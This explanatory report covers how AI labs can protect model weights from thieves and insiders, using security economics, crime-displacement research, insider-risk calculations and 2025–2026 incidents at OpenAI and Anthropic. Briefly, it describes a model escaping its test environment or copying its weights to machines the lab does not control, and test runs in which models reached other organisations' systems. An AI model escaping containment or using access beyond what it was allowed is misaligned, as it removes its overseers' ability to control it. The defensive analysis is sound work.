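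Assuming a total loss may also be too severe, because a lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy. Suppose the theft gives competitors an equivalent model and cuts the lab's earnings from 50 to 30 a round, and that further thefts of the same weights do no more damage. The lab would then earn 30 a round with no protection and lose 5 a round with full protection. On these figures, a lab that considered only its own profits would accept the theft.

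But whatever the thief does with the model could harm other people. Böhme and Moore note that their economic model leaves out such harm to the public, and that governments may need to respond when it is in a company's private interest to spend too little on security. A developer that waits might therefore be making a sound business decision while imposing an unacceptable risk on everyone else.

### Losses a lab can learn from

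A lab can recover from many of its losses. It can reset a stolen password, restore a service after an outage, and close the account of a customer who misuses a model. For losses like these, it can reasonably start with basic protections, watch what attackers do, and spend more where they succeed.

Leaked algorithmic insights are harder to recover from, because nobody can make a competitor forget a training method. The insights may lose value as other researchers discover them, and stolen weights may lose value as better models come out. A lab might therefore accept more risk with an old model than with its newest one, provided the old one couldn't do much harm if stolen.

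Containment failures also vary in how much the lab can fix afterwards. If a model leaves its test environment but reaches only an empty network that the lab controls, the lab can stop it and repair the flaw. If the model gets into another company's systems, the lab can stop it but may not be able to undo the damage. If the model copies its weights to a computer that the lab doesn't control, the lab may not even be able to stop it.

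A lab can often recover from the early steps of an attack, even when the final loss would be irreversible. A thief who has taken over an employee's laptop but not yet reached the weights has revealed a weakness with little harm done. The lab can learn from attacks on these early steps if it has already secured the last ones, such as access to the stored weights and their transfer out. This works only if somebody acts on the warnings, and OpenAI missed early signs of trouble in 2026.

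The lab also has to notice the attack. In the model, the defender learns from every attack which threat the attacker used, but a quiet intruder may leave no obvious trace. If a lab notices only one successful attack in five, an attacker can use the same weakness five times on average before the lab fixes it. In Böhme and Moore's example, the average loss before the fix would then rise from 25 to 125. Waiting to fix a weakness until after an attack therefore suits noisy, frequent attacks better than rare, quiet ones.

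A lab can pay people to test its defences and get some of the same information without suffering an attack. Heitzenrater and colleagues added pre-launch design reviews and software tests to the model. In one of their examples, 8 reviews and 24 tests cut the number of defences worth buying at launch from 11 to 3. The reviews and tests remove easy flaws, so each successive threat costs the attacker about 3.6 more than the last, instead of 1. Only three threats then cost 25 or less, and the tests remove nearly all the defender's uncertainty about which three they are.

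The size of this benefit depends on formulas that Heitzenrater and colleagues chose as plausible, and on their assumption that every repair is correct. They also modelled software, and a code review won't reveal which employee might accept a bribe. Still, finding a weakness through a simulated theft of model weights does much less harm than finding it through a real one.

### Card fraud after chip and PIN

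The model assumes that an attacker who finds one route closed moves straight to the next cheapest, at no extra cost. Criminologists call this displacement. British card fraud gives a long record of how criminals responded when banks fixed one weakness at a time.

Chip and PIN cost the banks £1 billion to £2 billion to introduce and became mandatory in 2005. The chip is harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and a thief with a stolen card also needs the PIN. The table shows losses on UK cards in millions of pounds. The figures for 2004 to 2008 are from Electronic Payments International, those for 2012 are from *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012, but how much do customers lose?* on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and the later ones are from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

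| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase (online, phone or post) | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 245.8 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 96.3 | 109.8 |

Losses on lost and stolen cards more than halved between 2004 and 2008, as the banks had hoped. Counterfeiting fell at first, then rose to 31% above its 2004 level. Criminals still copied the magnetic stripes of British cards but now used the copies at foreign cash machines that did not check the chip. Remote purchase fraud, which needs neither chip nor PIN, more than doubled. According to Böhme and Moore, the banks had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would change tactics.

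Counterfeiting finally fell when other countries also installed chip terminals. Losses dropped from £169.8 million in 2008 to £80.9 million in 2009 and £47.6 million in 2010, according to PYMNTS. The chip was already a strong defence, but criminals could avoid it as long as banks accepted the stripe anywhere.

Some of the increase in remote fraud would probably have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that fraud fell from 0.14% of card spending in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, even though total losses rose. We can't tell from the totals how many remote fraudsters had previously copied or stolen cards. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that the totals also omit losses that banks refused to refund. Some banks changed their terms to make customers liable for online payments confirmed with a password,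 so part of the fall in remote fraud after 2008 may reflect losses shifting to customers rather than less fraud.

Criminals have increasingly targeted the customers themselves. Card losses reached a ten-year low of £341 million in 2011, then rose 14% in 2012. Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* attributes the rise to crude methods such as confidence tricks and watching people type their PINs. Thieves were already using these methods when Anderson studied the banks two decades earlier. Banks later began confirming online purchases with one-time passcodes, and criminals now trick customers into revealing them.

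The passcodes seem to have made each fraud less profitable. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2016, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses barely changed. A lab could not count on the same benefit, because a single successful theft can give the thief all the weights, however many attempts came before it.

### Car thieves and other offenders

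Engine immobilisers provide a cleaner test. They prevent hot-wiring by stopping a car from starting without its key. The European Union required them in all new cars from October 1998, regardless of how likely a car was to be stolen. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule to compare theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, adjusting for model, age and calendar year.

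An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) estimated that an immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%, while the risk for older cars without one rose by 26%. It subtracted the second figure from the first to get an overall reduction of 46%, although the estimate for older cars was imprecise. The published version puts the overall reduction at 40%. Carmakers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one theft. Some thieves moved on to easier cars, but many seem to have given up.

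Few thieves found a way around the immobiliser itself. They could still steal the key or take the car away on a truck, but anecdotal evidence suggests that only a minority changed methods. Thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way to disable immobilisers, and this required preparation and technical knowledge.

The benefit varied with the type of car. The risk of theft fell by 68% for city cars and 75% for economy cars, but by only 31% to 34% for compact and mid-size cars. For executive cars the estimate was 16%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Expensive cars had been the most attractive to thieves before the rule. Police investigators gave a similar account, saying that immobilisers deterred joyriders and people who wanted a ride home more than professionals who stole cars to sell.

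Research on other crimes also suggests that offenders often don't switch to another target or method when a crime becomes harder to commit. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder. The evaluators had checked for this switching, known as displacement, more than 570 times, since one project might cover several places or types of crime. They found signs of it in 26% of these checks. In 27% they found the opposite, known as diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places or ways the project had not targeted. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) breaks the results down by what the offenders changed.

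| What changed | Number of checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the reduction the project achieved. A later review of 43 studies of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was uncommon. Guerette explains that many offenders know only a few places and methods, and that learning new ones takes effort. Some offend only because they come across an easy opportunity. Diffusion can occur because offenders don't know how far the new protection extends and overestimate the risk.

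The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved or the probability that a given offender will try again. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* notes that reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and that many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish whether crime had been displaced. Some displacement also goes undetected, for example when offenders move to another police area or switch to crimes that victims rarely report.

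### One target and a determined attacker

These findings come mostly from offenders who could choose among many victims or give up. A joyrider who can't start one car may try an older one or take the bus. An intelligence service ordered to obtain a particular lab's weights can't do either, so evidence on changes of target is little help in predicting what it would do. The closest comparison is with offenders who changed their method, but Guerette's figure of 22% comes from only 49 checks, 11 of which found displacement, and none of them involved an attack on an AI lab.

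The evidence suggests that more motivated attackers are more likely to try another route. Guerette expects career criminals to put more effort than opportunists into finding new opportunities and learning new skills. Immobilisers also had the least measurable effect on the cars that attracted professionals. A lab should therefore not assume that a state attacker has only a one-in-four chance of trying another route. Böhme and Moore's assumption that attackers move immediately to another route is a sensible basis for planning against a state attacker, particularly one that has prepared several routes in advance.

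The same assumption is probably too pessimistic for less determined attackers. Some amateurs and criminals may give up if the easiest route is fixed, even if the next one is only slightly harder. This makes it more reasonable to deal with recoverable attacks as they come.

Blocking a route may also delay a determined attacker. Guerette notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new places or learn new methods. The delay helps a lab if it gives staff time to detect the attacker or if the weights lose value before the attacker gets in. But a lab can't know how long the delay will last, and an attacker who was already working on several routes may lose almost no time.

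The lab should therefore close the routes to its most valuable weights before anyone tries them, including those that will become the easiest once it fixes the current weakest link. If it then catches a well-resourced attacker on one route, it should expect the next attempt to use another, quite possibly through someone who already has access.

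## Reducing the risk from people with access

A lab has to give some people access, because somebody must train the models, run them and repair the machines. But it can limit how many people can reach the weights and how much any of them can do alone. Those limits probably reduce the risk more than any vetting, monitoring or security training of staff.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of recruiting any given person who can copy the weights, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance of recruiting at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If copying the weights requires two people, the attacker needs at least two recruits, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.999ⁿ − n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹.

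| People with access | One recruit is enough | Two must collude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

If 1,000 people at a lab have access, cutting that number to 50 reduces the risk far more than a two-person rule alone. The rule becomes more valuable as fewer people have access. When the risk is small, halving the number of people with access roughly halves the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them, but quarters the chance of recruiting the two needed to get around the rule.

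Reducing the number of people with access to the model files often disrupts little work, because staff who run experiments through an interface don't need the files. Some will lose time when something breaks and they have to ask a colleague with access to look.

The two-person rule slows work more, especially at night. If each approver is independently available 60% of the time, nobody will be available 16% of the time with a pool of two, and 1% of the time with a pool of five. If a lab makes the pool too small, its engineers will soon ask for an emergency exception, which then becomes the easiest way in. To reduce that risk, the lab can make emergency access alert several people at once and expire after an hour.

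A shorter list could also attract more effort per person. If an attacker focuses on 50 people instead of 1,000, and this raises the chance of recruiting each one to 2%, the chance of recruiting at least one returns to 64% and the chance of recruiting at least two to 26%. The increase is unlikely to be that large, since every extra approach to the same person gives them another chance to report it. The lab should still avoid revealing who is on the list, which job titles on public profiles often do.

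Regulators could do part of this calculation if labs shared the numbers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report how many people hold each level of access, along with their vetting, monitoring and records of security violations. It suggests putting this in a confidential annex, because publishing details of the safeguards could help a malicious insider.

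### When the second person adds nothing

The 0.12% figure assumes that an honest approver always stops a dishonest request. In practice, people approve requests from colleagues they like, or approve the twentieth request of the day without reading it. If honest approvers approve a lone recruit's request 20% of the time, the risk with 50 people rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If they approve every request, the risk returns to 4.9% and requiring a second person only adds delay.

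A lab can measure this by submitting test requests that should be rejected and counting how many are approved. It can also require each request to give a specific reason that the approver can check. Otherwise the rule may exist only on paper, as it did at the bank that gave both master key chips to one engineer.

The calculation also assumes that people are recruited independently. If a recruit has a 10% chance of persuading a colleague to join, the chance of at least two recruits among 50 people is about 0.6%, five times the original figure. A shared grievance can raise the risk more. If a bitter dispute raises everyone's chance of recruitment from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one recruit goes up eightfold, to 39%, but the chance of at least two goes up about 75-fold, to 8.9%.

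Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, warn managers of nuclear sites against assuming that insiders won't conspire. Their cases, drawn from several fields, include the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Both were Sikhs, and the army had stormed the holiest Sikh shrine months earlier. Because the guards shared this grievance, the second was not an independent protection against the first.

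Choosing the approver from another team helps with both problems. If 50 engineers can make requests and only five people in a separate group can approve them, the attacker needs a recruit in each group. On the original assumptions, the chance of getting both is 4.9% × 0.5%, or about 0.02%. People in separate teams are also less likely to owe each other favours, although an approver who knows little about the work may find it harder to spot a bad request.

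### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments considered adding guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that extra guards can reduce security, for three reasons. Each new guard might be an insider threat. Guards may do less when they think others are watching, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

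An invented example illustrates the first reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that outsiders attack a site, each guard independently has a 60% chance of stopping them, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of working for an attacker. The total risk is very approximately the risk that outsiders get past every guard plus the risk that at least one guard works for an attacker.

| Guards | Outsiders get past them all | A guard is a recruit | Total risk |
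|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 0.10% | 2.10% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.32% | 0.30% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.62% |

The fifth guard makes the site slightly less secure, even though all five are as alert as the first. If guards shirked because they relied on each other, adding guards would start to reduce security at a smaller number. For example, if a guard working alone stops 60% of attacks, but three guards who rely on each other stop only 25% each, attackers have a 42% chance (0.75³) of getting past all three, compared with 40% for the lone guard.

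Sagan's argument shows that this can happen, but he had no measured rates to show how often it does. The first effect also depends on what a guard can do. The table assumes that one corrupt guard is enough for a theft, but a guard who can raise the alarm and can't open the vault adds much less risk. A lab should therefore let its monitoring staff see and stop transfers of the weights without letting them read the weights.

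Overcompensation is harder to prevent by design. A lab that has just installed expensive monitoring may grant access more freely because it expects to catch any misuse. The two-person rule can lead to the same mistake, since a manager may think it safe to add 100 people to the access list now that none of them can act alone.

### Vetting and monitoring

Vetting is meant to lower each person's chance of being recruited. In the calculation for a single recruit, halving that chance helps about as much as halving the number of people with access. But to match a cut from 1,000 people to 50, vetting would have to make each person one-twentieth as likely to be recruited, and no evidence suggests that it can.

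Screening is difficult because very few employees are spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, America's National Research Council (2003) imagined an agency that gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Even with a generous assumption about the test's accuracy, a threshold strict enough to catch eight of the spies also fails 1,598 innocent employees. A threshold that spares nearly all the innocent employees lets eight of the ten spies pass. Background checks use different evidence, but the spies they are meant to find are just as rare.

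Vetting can still rule out clear problems, such as false employment histories or undisclosed payments from a competitor. It slows hiring, sometimes by months, and requires people to disclose their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A lab that treats nationality as a sign of disloyalty could break discrimination law and alienate a large share of its researchers, while overlooking citizens who need money.

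A check at hiring also can't detect problems that develop later. Someone who joined with no debts may have them three years later, which is the argument for continuing checks. Bunn and Sagan caution against expecting colleagues to act on warning signs. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, other officers had heard him defend violent extremism, but his evaluations praised him. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and it is often easier for a supervisor to move the person to another unit.

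Monitoring is based on what people do rather than what they are like. Suppose that over a year it flags 90% of people recruited by an attacker and 1% of everyone else. If 1,000 people have access and one is a recruit, it flags about ten innocent employees and probably the recruit, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. If only 50 people have access and recruits are equally common among them, the proportion is the same, but the lab has only about one false alarm every two years. It can then investigate each alarm properly and apologise to anyone wrongly flagged. With ten false alarms a year, investigators may come to assume that every alarm is false.

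An insider can also avoid detection by stealing a little at a time. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to fall within the losses the plant's accounting allowed for. A lab that watches for large transfers of model weights therefore also has to add up the small ones.

Monitoring reduces trust, and how much depends on what the lab watches. Recording every action on the machines that hold the weights affects few people and concerns only their work. Reading private messages or tracking spending affects people's lives outside the lab and may create resentment that makes them easier for an attacker to recruit. The lab should also keep the logs where the staff who run the monitoring can't change them.

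Internal AI models make insiders more dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that staff may have access to models more capable than any on sale, and to versions without the usual safety filters. Limiting access to those versions to a short list of people is as useful as doing the same for the weights.

### Training people to spot deception

An honest employee can also give an attacker access by typing a password into a fake website. Many organisations respond with training, and several have let researchers test whether it works.

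*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing e-mails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They randomly assigned employees to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking, or to one of four kinds of training that appeared as soon as they clicked. The training was either general or specific to that e-mail, and either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

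On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently finished the mandatory annual security course fell for the e-mails about as often as those who had taken it long before. The wording of the e-mail mattered far more than training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the holiday policy. After eight months, more than half of employees had fallen for at least one message.

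One likely reason is that people ignored the training. In about three quarters of sessions, they spent a minute or less on the page. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing e-mails, but they chose to complete it, so they may already have been more careful.

Other large trials had similar results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that voluntary training after a click did not make people more resistant to phishing, and may have made them less so. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. In an earlier experiment, however, *School of Phish* (2009), Kumaraguru and colleagues studied 515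 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University and found that those who were trained still clicked less often 28 days later. Volunteers in a study may well pay more attention than hospital staff in the middle of a shift.

Even a larger effect might not help much, because the attacker needs only one person to make a mistake. Suppose 50 people with access each receive a deceptive e-mail, and training cuts each person's chance of clicking from 10% to 8.3%. The chance that at least one person clicks falls from 99.5% to 98.7%. To bring that below 5%, the lab would have to cut each person's chance to 0.1%.

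A single report, by contrast, can warn everyone. If each of the 50 has only a 5% chance of reporting the e-mail promptly, the chance that somebody does is 92%. In Hirshleifer's terms, clicking is a weakest-link problem and reporting is a best-shot one. Lain and colleagues found that employees with a button for reporting suspicious e-mails could detect new campaigns quickly and kept using it throughout the study. So a lab should probably spend its training time on how to report, and should never punish someone for reporting an e-mail after clicking on it.

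### Removing the decision

A hardware login key protects an employee's login even if a fake website fools them. The key is a small device that the employee plugs in or taps. It signs each login together with the address of the site the browser is actually visiting, so the real site rejects a signature made for a fake one.

Google measured how often several login methods stopped attempts to take over accounts (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019, *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking*).

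| Second step at login | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% |

People who choose to use a hardware key are probably more careful than average, which could explain part of the difference. But Google also required keys for all its staff from early 2017. *Google: Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* (Krebs, 2018) reported that the company had since confirmed no takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees.

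An attack on the internet company Cloudflare comes closer to a direct test. In *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), Cloudflare described text messages that sent its employees to a fake login page. Three employees typed in their passwords, but the attackers still couldn't log in because Cloudflare required every employee to use a hardware key. Around the same time, a very similar attack gave intruders access to systems at another company, Twilio.

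The keys cost tens of dollars each, are slightly inconvenient to use, and do not reduce privacy. However, they protect only the login. If an employee loses a key, someone has to decide whether to issue another, and an attacker can try to deceive that person instead. Keys also do not stop an attacker who already controls the employee's computer, or an employee who wants to help the attacker.

Labs can also use controls that don't rely on every employee's memory or judgement. Access can expire automatically, so that no manager has to remember to cancel it, and computers can run only approved programs, so that users don't have to recognise malicious ones. Each control needs someone who can grant exceptions, but the lab then has to protect a few decisions by specialists instead of thousands by everyone else.

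### Pay and treatment

Higher pay makes people more expensive to bribe, as in Schneier's safe example, but further pay rises are expensive for a lab if many people have access. Paying each person an extra $200,000 a year would cost $200 million a year for 1,000 people and $10 million for 50, so giving fewer people access also makes it cheaper to pay them well.

Pay does little to protect against threats, because an employee whose relatives live under a hostile government may cooperate without being paid. Someone in that position needs a person they can tell in confidence, and reason to believe that telling won't end their career. If the lab responds to a report of foreign pressure by permanently cancelling the employee's access, the next person under pressure will keep quiet.

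How a lab treats its staff may matter as much as money. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged their employers' computers. In 92% of them, the insider had first had a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. The study had no comparison group, and most people who have such experiences don't sabotage anything. Revenge is also a more obvious motive for sabotage than for selling model weights. But fair procedures and prompt removal of access when someone leaves are still worth having, and they don't require the lab to guess who is disloyal.

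### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026, prosecutors charged OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan with bugging the company's offices (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked for the company since July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted.

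According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but security footage showed him near it on several dates. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, which the FBI says recorded him entering and checking behind the television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

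Prosecutors also allege that he searched for information inside the company. According to ABC News, the complaint describes repeated queries about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. A court filing says he used an employee AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), adds that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

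These are allegations, and Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, based on a Wall Street Journal story). Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

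Much of the argument in court so far has been about whether the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room would flee. Prosecutors said he had been days from leaving for Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family's tickets for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged bugging (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). The magistrate, Alex Tse, saw a "significant" risk that he would not return to court and first kept him in jail (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

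On 24 November, Judge Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The day after Tse's decision, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives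 the trial date as 20 January.

Whoever put the recorder there got it into a room where executives discussed unreleased research and government business. A list of people with access to the weights would not have prevented this. The lab's staff found the device within about two days, which is fast, although they may have missed other devices or earlier recordings. The alleged searches would have been hard to recognise in advance, since people routinely look up meeting rooms. Vetting might not have raised concerns either. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and was weeks from an interview for citizenship.

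### Warnings from the staff

Reuters found that some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising security concerns with senior managers and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that any engineer with access to the company's code could read too much of its work. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

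The five are anonymous, and people who have left a company may remember it harshly. But one former researcher, Will DePue, has written publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, that its recent actions showed the programme was working, and that it had restricted access to sensitive work.

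Bunn and Sagan's first lesson is that managers shouldn't assume serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Staff often know which rules their colleagues ignore, as they did at the bank that abolished its two-person rule, so their warnings are readily available evidence of the easiest ways in. A lab can use them by giving each warning an owner and a deadline, and telling the person who raised it what happened.

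OpenAI had begun to put more effort into security before anyone found the recorder. In August the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Moving that many engineers greatly slows a company that is racing its competitors, which suggests that management had come to take the problem seriously. The number of engineers doesn't show how much safer the company became. Many of them will need broad access to the systems they are rebuilding, so the work may temporarily increase the number of people with access, which it is meant to reduce, and the company will have to revoke that access when they finish.

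## Securing vendors, spare copies and research know-how

A short access list protects only the copies of the model it covers. If a supplier's employee can use the model, or someone has left a second copy on a less guarded machine, an attacker can reach the model without approaching anyone on the list. The attacker may also settle for the know-how behind the model, which is spread too widely for one list to cover.

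### Suppliers and contractors

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only 40 companies use it because it was so good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group combined this person's access with details about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They were still using the model later that month, though reportedly not for hacking.

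Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and saw no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. The reports describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights, but the group didn't need the weights to get around Anthropic's restriction on who could use the model. Information from one supplier also made access through another more useful, a combination that a lab could easily miss if it reviews each supplier separately.

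David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The recruitment formula from the previous section supports his claim. If each company gave access to 50 people, and each person had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. Lindner also inferred that China had already breached the model. The incident doesn't establish that, although a state could presumably find a willing contractor at least as easily as a chat group did.

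Several labs can depend on the same supplier. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at the three companies involved one outside testing firm. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic checked its own tests after the breach of Hugging Face and found that six had led to unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, out of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. All six took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, which began its own investigation.

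Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but three organisations had intruders in their systems. A firm that runs many of the industry's riskiest tests would appear in many of the industry's incidents even if it were as careful as its clients, so the shared supplier doesn't prove that Irregular was careless. Still, a wrong setting at such a firm can affect several labs at once, and none of them can fix it alone.

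Other suppliers never handle a model but hold information that helps an attacker deceive people. In November 2025 an intruder copied customer data from Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords, payment details or conversations. OpenAI warned customers that someone could use the data to write convincing fake messages. It stopped using Mixpanel, widened its security reviews of other suppliers and raised its security requirements for all of them.

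Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. A lab that first hears of a supplier's breach after two weeks can do little to limit it, so the contract should set a deadline for reporting incidents. Dropping the supplier removes a way in for attackers only if the lab can do without the service. Otherwise, attackers can target the replacement, whose security may be no better.

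### Software that everyone uses

Much of a lab's software comes from people with whom it has no contract. In May 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into TanStack, a widely used collection of free programming tools. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the code reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of login credentials from internal code stores. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. It replaced the credentials and the digital certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so all users of its Mac apps had to update.

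OpenAI had already been working on this weakness. It had traced an earlier incident involving Axios, a programming library, to a wrong setting in an automated process. The process accepted whichever version of a component currently carried a certain label, without waiting for others to find problems in new releases. OpenAI then began installing protections against such attacks in stages, but the two devices hit in May had not yet received them.

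A partly installed defence can leave the weakest link unchanged. If a lab has updated 95% of its 5,000 laptops, 250 are still vulnerable, and malicious code that spreads through a popular library can infect any of them that downloads it. The lab should therefore start with the laptops that can reach the most sensitive systems. It can also require devices to be up to date before they get access, so that a laptop the rollout has missed can't open the code store.

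Outside testers are harder to do without than web analysts, because they check the lab's own judgement. A lab can have them work on its machines through temporary accounts, instead of giving them access from their own. This lets the lab monitor what the testers do and stop it if necessary, but being watched makes them somewhat less independent.

### Spare copies and wrong settings

A lab can also create an easier route for attackers by accident, because each use of a model can produce another copy of its weights. Researchers need the weights for experiments, engineers need them to run the public service, and some customers may want the model on their own premises. RAND's second security level for weights keeps them on servers and off laptops, which removes many possible copies, but the lab still has to find any copies on forgotten servers.

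Two mistakes that Anthropic confirmed in March 2026 exposed documents and code rather than weights. In the first, outsiders could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system that holds material for the company's website, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. The files included a draft about the model later released as Mythos and plans for a private gathering of European chief executives. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so.

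Anthropic learned about the mistake from a Fortune journalist and then closed access to the files. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (the settings of its website system) and said the material did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That may well be right, and many of the files were only unused banners and logos.

Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging, which pointed to an archive of the full code. People copied the code across the internet within hours. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not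 a security breach" and said it was taking steps to prevent a repeat.

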